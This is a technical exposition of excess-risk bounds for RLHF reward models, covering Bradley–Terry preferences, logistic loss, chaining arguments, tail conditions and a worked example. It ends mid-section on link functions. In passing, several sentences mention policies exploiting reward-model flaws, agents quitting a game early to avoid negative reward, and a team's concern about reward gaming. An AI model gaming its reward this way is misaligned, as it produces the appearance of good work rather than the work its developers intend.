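# Excess-Risk Bounds for Reward Models Learned from Human Preferences: Unbounded Rewards, Heavy-Tailed Feedback and Adaptive Labels

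## What is a reward model, and what does its excess risk measure?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers fit it to human judgements and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is a proxy for what people prefer, so its errors carry over into the language model.

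A reward model's *excess risk* is how much worse it predicts new human choices, on average, than the best function in some reference class. Statistical learning theory can bound this error. In *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization*, Balázs, Szepesvári and György (2018) proved such a bound using a technique called chaining. Their result allows unbounded noise and predictions, but requires that extreme values be rare and that the data be independent draws from one distribution. Reward models do not obviously meet either condition.

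### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the *policy*, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone must first specify what earns reward, which is hard to do well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and they doubt that anyone could easily write a suitable reward function for a household robot. Learning the reward from people avoids writing it by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this idea to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours.

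Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version that became standard for language models. Developers start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on demonstrations, that is, prompts with good answers. They then show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses score highly. In symbols, the policy π should maximise

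E[r(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, a is a response that π generates, and r is the reward model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough can exploit its flaws.

In 2026, learned reward models work alongside rewards that a program can check. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage that sends each sample to either an automatic verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. Tests can show whether code works, but open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives helpfulness as the case where a learned score is worth its drawbacks. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues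 (2026) ran RLHF as the last of eight stages because they saw a real risk of the policy gaming its reward in that stage. The stage raised their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped scalar reward models, which give each response a single score, and had the language model itself judge responses against rubrics. The theory of excess risk for preference comparisons concerns scalar reward models.

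### From a comparison to a loss

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. In the example, models are asked who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the longer answer. That choice ranks the two answers without scoring them.

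Getting from orderings to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Let u = r(x, a) − r(x, b) be the reward difference between responses a and b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. This form of the model treats all annotators as alike, and ignoring the variation among them can bias the estimate. Liu and colleagues review variants that multiply u by a reliability factor for each annotator or fit different rewards for different people.

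Now code the label as y = +1 if the annotator prefers a and y = −1 if the annotator prefers b. Under the Bradley–Terry model the observed label has probability σ(yu). The negative logarithm of that probability is the *logistic loss*:

ln(1 + exp(−yu)).

If the fitted difference is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label that agrees with it and 2.13 for a label that disagrees. For confident mistakes, the loss grows roughly linearly with the size of the fitted difference. Choosing the reward function with the smallest average loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model.

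The simplest reward is linear, r(x, a) = η·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a vector of features that a pretrained language model computes from the text and η is a vector of weights. Fitting η is ordinary logistic regression on the feature difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). Liu and colleagues list feature vectors with 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with η.

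The loss depends only on the reward difference u, so adding an amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, even if the amount varies between prompts. Comparisons therefore identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If one response scores 4 and a response to a different prompt scores 2, we can't conclude that the first is better. This ambiguity does no harm when the policy is trained, since c(x) adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. Direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the ambiguity because a normalising term that depends only on the prompt cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

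### Risk, empirical risk and excess risk

Write z for the whole input, meaning the prompt and both responses, and f(z) for the reward difference that a candidate reward model assigns to it. Let μ be the distribution that generates the pairs (z, y). The *risk* of f is its expected loss on a new draw from μ:

R(f) = E[ln(1 + exp(−y f(z)))].

The *empirical risk* R_n(f) is the average of the same loss over the n labelled comparisons in the sample. Developers can't minimise R(f) directly because μ is unknown, so they minimise R_n(f) instead, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The definition that Balázs and colleagues use allows a penalty, for example on large weights. It also allows inexact minimisation, since the fitted function need only come within some slack α of the smallest penalised empirical risk.

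*Random design* means the inputs are random as well as the labels. Here, each input is a prompt with two responses, drawn independently from a fixed distribution μ. In a fixed design, an experimenter sets the inputs in advance, only the labels are random, and error is measured only at those inputs. Random design is the relevant setting because a reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data. Guarantees in this setting cover new draws from μ but not draws from any other distribution.

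The excess risk of f relative to a reference class F* is

R(f) − min R(g), with the minimum over all g in F*.

F* might contain all linear rewards with weights up to a certain size. The subtraction matters because some loss is unavoidable. If the true reward difference between two responses is 1, annotators choose the worse response 27% of the time, and even the true reward function has an expected loss of 0.582. A model that predicts a difference of 2 has an expected loss of 0.665, so its excess is 0.083. On a pair that splits annotators evenly, no function can have an expected loss below ln 2, about 0.693. A held-out loss of 0.6 may therefore come from a nearly perfect reward model or from a poor one, depending on how much the annotators disagree.

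Excess risk is also relative to F*. If no function in F* comes close to people's real preferences, a function can have zero excess risk and still predict badly.

### How heavy is a tail?

The average loss over a sample is a good guide to the risk only if a handful of extreme values cannot dominate it. That depends on the *tails* of the random quantities involved, meaning the probability of values far from the centre. A standard way to measure tails is the *Orlicz norm*. For a random variable W and an order q of at least 1, the norm is the smallest scale B for which

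E[exp(|W/B|^q)] ≤ 2.

Markov's inequality turns a finite norm into a bound on the tail, which Balázs and colleagues state as P(|W| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/B)^q).

A variable is *sub-Gaussian* if its norm of order 2 is finite. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution; a standard normal variable has B ≈ 1.63. A variable is *subexponential* if its norm of order 1 is finite. Every sub-Gaussian variable is subexponential, but the square of a normal variable is subexponential and not sub-Gaussian. *Sub-Weibull* variables generalize these definitions to any order θ > 0, with tails bounded by exp(−t^θ) up to scale. Orders below 1 allow tails heavier than exponential. The theory of Balázs and colleagues covers only orders of at least 1, where the Orlicz norm satisfies the triangle inequality and is therefore a norm.

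A variable W is *heavy-tailed* if its exponential moment E[exp(λ|W|)] is infinite for every λ > 0. Some heavy-tailed variables still satisfy a sub-Weibull bound with θ below 1. Others have only a few finite moments, perhaps just a mean and a variance.

The table gives upper bounds on the probability of exceeding 5 and 10 scale units. The unit is B, or its analogue for θ = 1/2, except in the finite-variance row, where it is the root mean square.

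| Class | Bound at t units | Beyond 5 units | Beyond 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian (θ = 2) | 2 exp(−t²) | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Subexponential (θ = 1) | 2 exp(−t) | 0.013 | 0.00009 |
| Sub-Weibull with θ = 1/2 | 2 exp(−√t) | 0.21 | 0.085 |
| Heavy-tailed, finite variance only | 1/t² | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At these distances the finite-variance bound is smaller than the sub-Weibull bound, but the sub-Weibull bound becomes the smaller one just below 100 units. At 1,000 units it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the finite-variance bound is 10⁻⁶.

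The word "subexponential" has two meanings, and no distribution satisfies both. Here, as in work on concentration inequalities, it means that a distribution's tails are no heavier than exponential. In the probability literature on heavy tails, it means that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single draw does. Large sums then come from one large draw, and the tail is heavier than any exponential.

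A tail class describes a single random quantity. Reward modelling has four to distinguish: the label, the input features, the reward difference, and the reward model's error on the responses of an optimised policy. Any one of them can have light tails while another has heavy tails.

### Covering numbers and entropy

Tail bounds control the gap between empirical risk and risk for a single function. But ERM searches a whole class and may pick a function because its empirical risk is misleadingly low. A guarantee must therefore hold for every function in the class at once, so it must depend on the size of the class. Most classes of interest are infinite, but we can still measure their size at a given resolution. For a given distance between functions and a radius ε, the *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, with centres in the class, that cover the class. The *entropy*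 is its logarithm, H(ε) = ln N(ε).

Consider weight vectors in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, with ε no larger than R. Pick as many points in the ball as possible, all more than ε apart. Balls of radius ε around these points cover everything, since otherwise there would be room for another point. Balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. Comparing volumes, there can be at most (1 + 2R/ε)^d points, which is at most (3R/ε)^d. Hence

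H(ε) ≤ d ln(3R/ε).

In two dimensions, with R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 900 balls. With the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 7B, it is 30^4096 balls, whose logarithm, the bound on the entropy, is about 13,900. Halving the radius adds about 2,840. The entropy bound grows in proportion to the dimension but only logarithmically as the radius shrinks. A cover of the weights also gives a cover of the linear reward models, because if feature differences have length at most D, weight vectors within ε of each other produce reward differences within Dε of each other. Chaining combines the entropies of successively finer covers into a single bound.

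### Excess loss, preference probabilities and rewards

A bound on excess risk limits a difference in expected logistic loss, which may not be the error that matters to someone using a reward model. Forecasting which response annotators will choose requires a small error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured for example by the average of |σ(f(z)) − σ(u(z))|, where u(z) is the true reward difference. Training a policy requires the rewards themselves to be accurate, up to a constant for each prompt, and a natural measure of this error is the average of |f(z) − u(z)| or of its square. For the pair with a true difference of 1 and a fitted difference of 2, the excess loss is 0.083, the error in probability is 0.15 (88% instead of 73%), and the error in the reward difference is 1.

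A bound on one of these quantities need not hold for the others. Balázs and colleagues give an example with squared loss, following an observation by Shamir. The outcome has mean 1, but the best function in the class is the constant 1/2, because the class contains no larger constant. The constant 0.49 has a squared distance of 0.0001 from that best function, but its excess risk is 0.0101, about a hundred times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the constant approaches 1/2. With the logistic loss, what a small excess risk implies about rewards depends on how large the reward differences can be.

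## How does chaining bound the excess risk of a fitted model?

Since ERM may pick a function whose empirical risk is misleadingly low, a bound on its excess risk must hold over the whole class at once. Chaining achieves this with a sequence of covers. It developed from simpler arguments that use one cover or none.

### From one function to a cover

Let X_f be the gap between risk and empirical risk for a function f. If the n comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss minus its mean has an Orlicz norm of order 2 of at most S, then the same norm of X_f is at most a constant times S/√n. With probability at least 1 − κ, X_f is then at most (S/√n) · √ln(2/κ), up to the same constant.

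Now take N functions. The probability that at least one of them exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. Allowing each function a failure probability of κ/N gives

max X_f ≤ (S/√n) · √ln(2N/κ).

The bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions. With κ = 0.05, the bound for a million functions is 2.2 times the bound for one.

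An infinite class needs a cover first. We apply the union bound to the N(ε) centres and add an allowance for the distance from f to the nearest centre. If moving a function by ε changes X_f by at most Tε, then

sup X_f ≤ (S/√n) · √(H(ε) + ln(2/κ)) + Tε.

A smaller radius shrinks the allowance but raises the entropy. For linear functions, the entropy grows only with ln(1/ε), so even a much smaller radius raises it little. The entropy grows faster for richer classes. For example, functions on an interval whose slopes all stay within a fixed limit have entropy of order 1/ε, so the best radius is about n^(−1/3), and the bound shrinks no faster than that.

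If the lowest training loss in a class is high, the lowest achievable risk is probably high too. This inference needs no cover or union bound, because the lowest training loss cannot exceed the training loss of the function with the lowest risk, which is a single function that does not depend on the sample. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (Wu and Yang, 2026) proves a lower bound of this kind whose confidence does not depend on the number of parameters. Inferring from a low training loss that the class contains a good function is harder. It does require a cover, and the paper's result needs a sample much larger than the dimension of the parameter set. The paper allows unbounded losses, but still assumes independent draws from one distribution and Gaussian or exponential moments.

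### Chaining and the entropy integral

The single-cover bound is loose because the term Tε allows for the worst-case step from f to its centre. That step is an average over n draws, so it typically fluctuates by about ε/√n rather than ε.

Chaining exploits this. Suppose every function lies within β of some starting function f_0. Take covers of radius β/2, β/4, β/8 and so on, and link each point of a cover to the nearest point of the next coarser one. A path of ever shorter steps then leads from f_0 to any function in the class. At radius β/2^k there are at most N(β/2^(k+1)) different steps, and each fluctuates by about Sβ/(2^k √n), where S is now the norm per unit of distance. The union bound prices all the steps of that length at about

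(Sβ / (2^k √n)) · √H(β/2^(k+1)).

Summing over k gives at most a constant times (S/√n) · ∫ √H(s) ds. The integral is called *Dudley's entropy integral*. The failure probability must also be split across all the steps, so successive covers get κ/4, κ/8, κ/16 and so on. The chain can stop at a small radius δ, where the worst-case allowance accounts for the remaining error.

When the entropy is 1/s, the integral from 0 to 1 equals 2, and the bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/3). For 100,000 comparisons, those rates are about 0.003 and 0.02 before constants. Linear classes gain much less, because chaining only removes the logarithm from √(d ln n / n).

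### Generic chaining

The entropy integral takes the worst function at each radius and adds up these worst cases, although a function that is hard to approximate at one radius may be easy at another. Michel Talagrand's *generic chaining* adds up the steps along each function's own path and takes the worst case only at the end. Let F_0, F_1, F_2, … be subsets of the class F, with one function in F_0 and at most 2^(2^k) functions in F_k. Talagrand's functional is

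γ_α(F) = inf sup Σ 2^(k/α) · dist(f, F_k).

The sum runs over k, the supremum over functions f, and the infimum over all such sequences of subsets. The tail has order α, which is 2 in the sub-Gaussian case. Bahmani (2023), in *Instance-dependent uniform tail bounds for empirical processes*, explains that moving the supremum inside the sum leads back to the entropy integral. The functional is therefore at most a constant times the integral.

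γ_2 can be much smaller than the entropy integral. Let g_1, g_2, … be independent standard normal variables, and let X_k = g_k/√(1 + ln k). The largest |X_k| is finite because the shrinking scale offsets the growth of the maximum. Roughly exp(1/ε²) of these variables have a standard deviation above ε, and any two of them are at least 1.4ε apart. The entropy is therefore about 1/ε², its square root is about 1/ε, and the entropy integral is infinite. Talagrand proved that for Gaussian processes like this one, γ_2 equals the expected supremum up to constants, so γ_2 is finite here.

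Dirksen (2015), in *Tail bounds via generic chaining*, turned this method into a bound on probabilities. Suppose that for some α > 0 every pair of functions satisfies P(|X_f − X_g| ≥ u · dist(f, g)) ≤ 2 exp(−u^α). Then, for any u ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − exp(−u^α/α),

sup |X_f − X_(f_0)| ≤ e^(1/α) · (C · γ_α(F) + u · D · diam(F)),

where C and D depend only on α. Higher confidence means a larger u, which multiplies only the diameter of the class and leaves its complexity alone. For α = 2, Dirksen gives C ≤ 86 and D ≤ 9 without trying to optimise them. The theorem does not assume independence, only the tail bound on differences. Dirksen derives a version for martingales, which are sequences whose next step has mean zero given the past.

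Balázs and colleagues use the standard entropy integral. Generic chaining would replace their integral with a functional that is sometimes much smaller, and it would take the confidence level out of the integral. It would also help with subexponential losses, for which their integral contains the entropy itself, multiplied by 1/√n. Dirksen's bound for averages of subexponential variables has γ_2/√n + γ_1/n, so the entropy appears without a square root only in the 1/n term. With an entropy of 1,000, this makes the 1/√n term about 30 times smaller, although most of the reduction comes from Bernstein's inequality, which an entropy integral could also use. However, good subsets F_k for generic chaining are hard to find, and Bahmani notes that guessing may be the only way to find them.

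### Why the excess risk can shrink like 1/n

So far every bound has had 1/√n in front. To do better, Balázs and colleagues compare the excess risk with more than its empirical counterpart. Write D(f, g) for the loss of f minus the loss of g on a single draw, and f* for the best function in the reference class. The excess risk is L(f) = E[D(f, f*)], and L_n(f) is the average of D(f, f*) over the sample. For the fitted function f_n and any constant c > 1,

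L(f_n) = [L(f_n) − c · L_n(f_n)] + c · L_n(f_n).

If ERM searched a class containing f*, with no penalty and no slack, f_n would fit the sample at least as well as f*, so L_n(f_n) ≤ 0. The excess risk would then be at most the bracketed term, which is at most its supremum over the class.

With c = 1 the bracket has mean zero for each fixed f. With c > 1 its mean is −(c − 1)L(f), so a function with a large excess risk starts with a large handicap. Suppose the variance of D(f, f*) is at most v · L(f), as it often is for curved losses. After a union bound over functions with entropy H, the random part of the bracket is roughly c√(v · L(f) · H/n). Subtracting (c − 1)L(f) and maximising over all possible values of L(f) gives

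c² v H / (4(c − 1)n).

With c = 2, this expression equals vH/n. The square root disappears because functions with large fluctuations also have large handicaps. The expression is infinite at c = 1.

The proof gets this gain from an extra first step in the chain. Suppose a random variable W_f satisfies E[exp(W_f/θ)] ≤ 1 for each of N functions f. By Markov's inequality and the union bound, the largest W_f is at most θ ln(N/κ) with probability at least 1 − κ. The average of n independent copies of W_f satisfies the same condition with θ/n in place of θ, whereas averaging reduces an Orlicz norm only by a factor of order √n. Balázs and colleagues therefore use the exponential condition for the coarsest cover and ordinary chaining for the finer ones.

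Replacing the centre of each ball with the function in the ball that has the lowest excess risk lets the two parts be combined. Moving from that function to any other in the ball cannot raise the mean of the bracket, so the finer chain has to control only the fluctuations.

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, obtain a similar first step differently, by subtracting C times each function's squared values from a random process on the sample. For a finite set of N functions, the expected maximum of the resulting process is at most ln N/(2Cn), again without a square root.

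### The theorem and its five conditions

Theorem 1 of Balázs and colleagues assumes n independent draws from one distribution. It takes a failure probability κ between 0 and 1, a distance ψ between functions, and a number r_0 ≥ 0. ERM searches a class F_n, which may depend on the data. F is a larger class that may depend on the sample size but not on the sampled values, and F(r_0) is the set of functions in F whose excess risk exceeds r_0/n. The conditions are as follows.

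- C1: With probability at least 1 − κ/4, F_n lies inside F and contains a smaller class G_n. This makes room for practical steps such as centring the features with sample means, which makes F_n random.
- C2: With probability at least 1 − κ/4, some function in G_n fits the sample nearly as well as f* does. More exactly, the lowest value over G_n of L_n(f) plus the penalty, plus the optimisation slack, is at most B*. For exact, unpenalised ERM with f* in G_n, B* = 0.
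- C3: Nearby functions have similar losses. For all f and g in F(r_0), D(f, g) ≤ G · ψ(f, g), where G depends on the draw but not on f or g. With probability at least 1 − κ/4, the expectation of G plus its sample average is at most T.
- C4: The fluctuations of D(f, g) around its mean have light tails, in proportion to distance. For q = 1 or q = 2, their Orlicz norm of order q is at most S · ψ(f, g).
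- C5: There are numbers r in (0, 1] and θ > 0 such that E[exp((r · L(f) − D(f, f*))/θ)] ≤ 1 for every f in F(r_0). Here r is 1/c, and this is the exponential condition for the first step of the chain.

A linear reward model with the logistic loss illustrates C3. The slope of the loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so D(f, g) is at most the length of the feature difference times the distance between the two weight vectors. The length can serve as G and the distance as ψ. The set of weights can be a bounded ball with finite entropy even when the rewards are unbounded.

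Under C1 to C5, for any radii ε ≥ δ ≥ 0, the excess risk of f_n is with probability at least 1 − κ at most

(1/r) · [ θ · (H(ε) + ln(4/κ))/n + (32S/√n) · I + 8δT + B* ] + r_0/n,

where I is the integral from δ to ε of (2H(s) + ln(32ε/(sκ)))^(1/q) ds, and H is the entropy of F(r_0) under ψ.

The term with θ comes from the coarsest cover. The term with I accounts for the chain from radius ε down to δ, and its entropy has a factor of 2 because the chain tracks both a function and its replacement centre. The term 8δT is a worst-case bound on the contribution from scales below δ. B* includes penalties, optimisation slack and any error that arises because the class does not contain f*. The term r_0/n covers the functions that the proof leaves out of F(r_0), whose excess risk is already at most r_0/n.

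The person applying the theorem chooses ε and δ. A small ε shortens the chain but makes the coarse cover larger. Setting ε = δ removes both the integral and C4.

### Three kinds of loss

C5 is the unfamiliar condition, and Lemma 3 of Balázs and colleagues derives it from more standard ones. Let Δ = f(z) − f*(z) be the difference between the two predictions. The *Bernstein condition* requires

E[Δ²] ≤ C · L(f)

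for every f in the class, so that a function with low excess risk must also be close to f*. The lemma splits the loss difference into a product, D = (D/Δ) · Δ. It assumes that D/Δ has an Orlicz norm of at most M₁, of order q₁, and that Δ has one of at most M₂, of order q₂, with 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ ≤ 1. For the squared loss with sub-Gaussian noise and predictions, both orders are 2. Bounded predictions with subexponential noise are also allowed, with q₁ = 1 and q₂ = ∞.

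C5 then holds for any r below 1, any t > 1 and any θ of at least

4t · K_n^(2/min(q₁, q₂)) · max{4M₁²C/((t − 1)(1 − r)), M₁M₂}.

The factor K_n is logarithmic and depends on how peaked the distribution of Δ can be. The proof bounds the moments of the product D in terms of E[Δ²], then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the exponential moment of D. The Bernstein condition allows E[Δ²] to be replaced with C · L(f). For θ this large, the negative mean in C5 outweighs the fluctuations. How fast the excess risk falls depends on whether C and θ stay fixed as n grows.

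**Bounded losses.** If |D| is at most M, no Bernstein condition is needed. Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the exponential moments of bounded variables, gives C5 with θ = nM²/(2(1 − r)r_0). This θ grows with n, so r_0 must grow too. Balancing the coarse-cover term against r_0/n gives r_0 of order M√(nH). The excess risk is then of order M√(H/n), which is the *slow rate*, n^(−1/2).

**Lipschitz losses.** A loss is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded, here by M₁. Predictions may be unbounded as long as Δ has light tails. Every function in F(r_0) has excess risk above r_0/n, and E[Δ²] is at most 2M₂², so the Bernstein condition holds automatically with C = 2nM₂²/r_0. This C also grows with n, and the rate is again slow, of order M₁M₂√(H/n) up to logarithms.

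Slow rates are sometimes unavoidable, and Wu and Yang cite a general lower bound by Shahar Mendelson that shows this. A biased coin is one example. Let the outcome be 0 or 1, with P(1) equal to either 1/2 + 1/(2√n) or 1/2 − 1/(2√n), and let the prediction be a constant between 0 and 1. The expected absolute loss is then linear in the prediction, and choosing the wrong endpoint gives an excess risk of 1/√n. After n tosses, even the best guess about the direction of the bias is wrong about 16% of the time. Balázs and colleagues suggest another example, estimating the centre of a normal distribution under absolute loss, but it does not give a slow rate. The expected loss there is curved around the median, and the sample median has an excess risk of only about 0.63/n.

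**Strongly convex losses.** A loss is m-strongly convex if its value at the midpoint of any two predictions is below the average of their losses by at least m/8 times the squared distance between the predictions. Suppose that f* is at least as good as the midpoint of f and f*, which is true when the class is convex and f* is its best member. Averaging the inequality over draws then gives the Bernstein condition with C = 4/m, which does not depend on n. The excess risk is therefore of order H/n up to logarithms, which is called the *fast rate*. The squared loss has m = 2, so C = 2.

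Balázs and colleagues also apply this to logistic regression with predicted probabilities between λ and 1 − λ, where C = 4(1 − λ)² and M₁ = 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, M₁ is 100 and no reward difference may exceed 4.6 in absolute value. Their convexity condition applies to predicted probabilities, and a class that is convex in rewards need not be convex in probabilities. The logistic loss also flattens as the reward difference grows, so unbounded rewards need a separate argument.

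### A rare feature

Earlier fast-rate bounds for unbounded functions needed an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Learning subgaussian classes* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) requires the sub-Gaussian norm of every difference between two functions to be at most L times its root mean square, and all the constants in its bound depend on L. Liang and colleagues need a bounded *kurtosis*, E[Δ⁴]/E[Δ²]², which is 3 for a normal variable with mean zero. Both the sample size they require and their lower limit on the error grow with the kurtosis.

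Balázs and colleagues give a simple problem where these assumptions fail. It has three features: a standard normal variable, a rare binary variable and the constant 1. The binary variable equals 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise, so it has mean zero. The outcome is normal with mean 1. The class contains all linear functions with a weight vector of length at most 1/2, and the best of them is the constant 1/2.

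Some functions in the class differ from the best one by a small multiple of the binary feature plus a much smaller constant. Their Δ has almost the same kurtosis as the feature, which is 98 for p = 0.01 and 998 for p = 0.001. The ratio in Lecué and Mendelson's condition also grows as p shrinks, from about 4.6 for p = 0.01 to 33 for p = 0.0001, compared with 1.63 for a normal variable. The feature is bounded in every case, but that does not keep the kurtosis or the ratio small. A reward model could easily have such a feature, for example one that records whether exactly one of the two responses is a refusal.

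In Lemma 3 the kurtosis appears only inside a logarithm:

K_n = 4 ln(4 · min{kurtosis^(1/4), nM₁M₂/r_0}),

where the kurtosis is the largest in the class. K_n is 6.6 for a kurtosis of 3, 10.1 for 98 and 12.5 for 998. The price stays low because the proof truncates large values, and exponential tails make the truncated part tiny. The minimum also sets a ceiling. With n = 100,000 and r_0 = M₁M₂, K_n cannot exceed 52, however rare the feature is.

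The kurtosis can therefore be unbounded, and the excess risk in this example is of order ln(n)/n. Balázs and colleagues found only one earlier result that covers this example, with a rate of √(ln(n)/n). At n = 100,000, the two rates are about 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

### Least squares

For linear regression with the squared loss, Balázs and colleagues work out the whole bound. Let the weights have length at most A, and let the centred features and outcomes have sub-Gaussian norms of at most ρ_x and ρ_y. The excess risk of least squares is then, up to logarithms, of order

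d · max{Aρ_x, ρ_y}² / n.

The proof sets ε = δ and uses only the coarse cover and the worst-case allowance, not the entropy integral, so generic chaining would not improve it.

The analysis also covers ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. Setting λ = √(d/n) gives a slow rate with no limit on A. If the features vary enough in every direction, setting λ = d/n gives a fast rate.

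Ohad Shamir conjectured in 2015 that least squares does better on bounded data, with max{(Aρ_x)², dρ_y²} in place of d · max{Aρ_x, ρ_y}². Balázs and colleagues described their result as nearly proving this. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020) disproved the conjecture in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*. They constructed a distribution with features and outcomes of size at most 1, and weights of length up to about √d, where the expected excess risk is at least of order d^(3/2)/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower bound is 1,000/n when d = 100, while the conjecture would give d/n = 100/n and the bound of Balázs and colleagues gives d²/n = 10,000/n.

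In the construction, most feature vectors are dense and a few are sparse. Least squares overfits the sparse ones because they influence the fit so strongly. The class is convex and the Bernstein condition holds, so these properties guarantee the 1/n rate but not the best dependence on dimension. A non-linear predictor achieves d/n on the same problem.

### A worked example

Consider a linear model with d = 100 features, weights in a ball of radius 1, and n = 100,000 comparisons. A cover of radius 1/n is fine enough, since the allowance below it is of order T/n. The volume bound for a ball gives an entropy of at most

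d · ln(3n) = 100 × 12.61 ≈ 1,261.

Dividing by n gives about 0.013, the size of the fast-rate term before constants. The slow-rate term is the square root of this, about 0.11. Reducing the slow-rate term to 0.013 would take about 11 million comparisons.

The constants greatly affect the bound. Suppose the squared loss is scaled so that D and D/Δ are both at most 1 in absolute value, which means no function can have an excess risk above 1. With r = 1/2 and the best r_0, the argument for bounded losses gives a bound of 0.32. Applying Bernstein's inequality directly to D gives θ = 7/3 and a bound of 0.059, so the fast rate is an improvement at this sample size. Lemma 3 is more general but has larger constants. If D/Δ and Δ are instead sub-Gaussian with norms of at most 1, and the kurtosis is at most 3, the smallest θ it allows is about 450. This gives a bound of about 11, even though the excess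 risk still cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 16 million comparisons. The theorem shows how the error scales with d and n, but in this setting it gives no useful guarantee for a model trained on 100,000 comparisons.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Splitting the excess risk and using the fact that ERM fits the sample best involve no probability. The other steps in the proof of Theorem 1 and in the least-squares proof rely on independence, identical distribution or exponential moments, as follows.

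| Step | Independence | Identical distribution | Exponential moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring with sample means (C1, least squares) | Not used | Yes: all draws share one mean | Yes: sub-Gaussian features and outcomes |
| Limiting the average of G (C3) | Not used for least squares | Yes: all draws share one tail scale | Yes for least squares, where G is subexponential |
| Treating L_n(f) as an estimate of L(f) | Not used | Yes: each D(f, f*) has mean L(f) | Not used |
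| Proving C5 for one draw | Not used | Not used | Yes, or bounded losses |
| Passing from C5 to the sample average | Yes: the expectation of a product becomes a product of expectations | Yes: one r and θ serve every draw | Yes |
| Passing from C4 to the sample average | Yes: the norm falls from S to 4S/√n | Yes: all draws share one mean and one S | Yes |
| Union bounds over covers | Not used | Not used | Yes: they keep the cost logarithmic in N |
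| Turning the result into a bound on the expected excess risk | Not used | Not used | Yes: the failure probability must fall fast enough to integrate |
| Applying the bound to new comparisons | Not used | Yes: new draws come from the same distribution | Not used |

The argument uses independence only to pass from one draw to the average, once under C4 and once under C5. Dirksen's martingale version shows that the finer chain does not need independence if the differences still have light tails.

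Some of the exponential-moment assumptions are less necessary than others. In general, C3 needs only a finite mean for G, because Markov's inequality then bounds the sample average, although T grows like 1/κ. C5 restricts only the tail of D(f, f*) where f does much better than f* on a single draw, but Lemma 3 assumes light tails on both sides. Some of the loss from heavier tails comes from ERM itself rather than from the proof. Lecué and Mendelson show that ERM over a convex class is optimal for sub-Gaussian problems, and note that under weaker tail assumptions it no longer achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and confidence.

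## Can preference labels be heavy-tailed?

A label that records which of two responses an annotator chose cannot be heavy-tailed. It has only two possible values, so its noise is sub-Gaussian whatever produced the choice. Heavy-tailed noise in people's judgement instead changes how often they choose the better response at a given reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model is then wrong, and the fitted rewards stay biased however many comparisons developers collect.

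### Why a binary label has light tails

As before, the label is +1 or −1, and p is the probability of +1 for a given input. The label's mean is 2p − 1, so the noise around it is 2(1 − p) with probability p and −2p otherwise. Its absolute value never exceeds 2. A variable bounded by M has an Orlicz norm of order 2 of at most M/√(ln 2), which is about 2.4 for the label noise. Because the two noise values lie 2 apart, Hoeffding's lemma also shows that the exponential moments of the noise are no larger than those of a standard normal variable. Both bounds hold regardless of how the annotator chose the label.

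The logistic loss preserves this property. For a fitted difference f it equals

ln(1 + exp(f)) − f · (1 + y)/2.

The label appears only in the last term, so switching it changes the loss by exactly |f|. A very large loss therefore requires a very large prediction. With squared loss and numerical feedback, a single outlying score of 1,000 gives a loss of a million even when the model predicts 0.

### How latent noise becomes a choice probability

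Suppose an annotator perceives each response's reward with some error and picks the response that seems better. Let W be the error on response b minus the error on response a, with distribution function F. If W is continuous, the annotator prefers a with probability P(W < u) = F(u), where u is the true reward of a minus that of b. Statisticians call F the *link function*.

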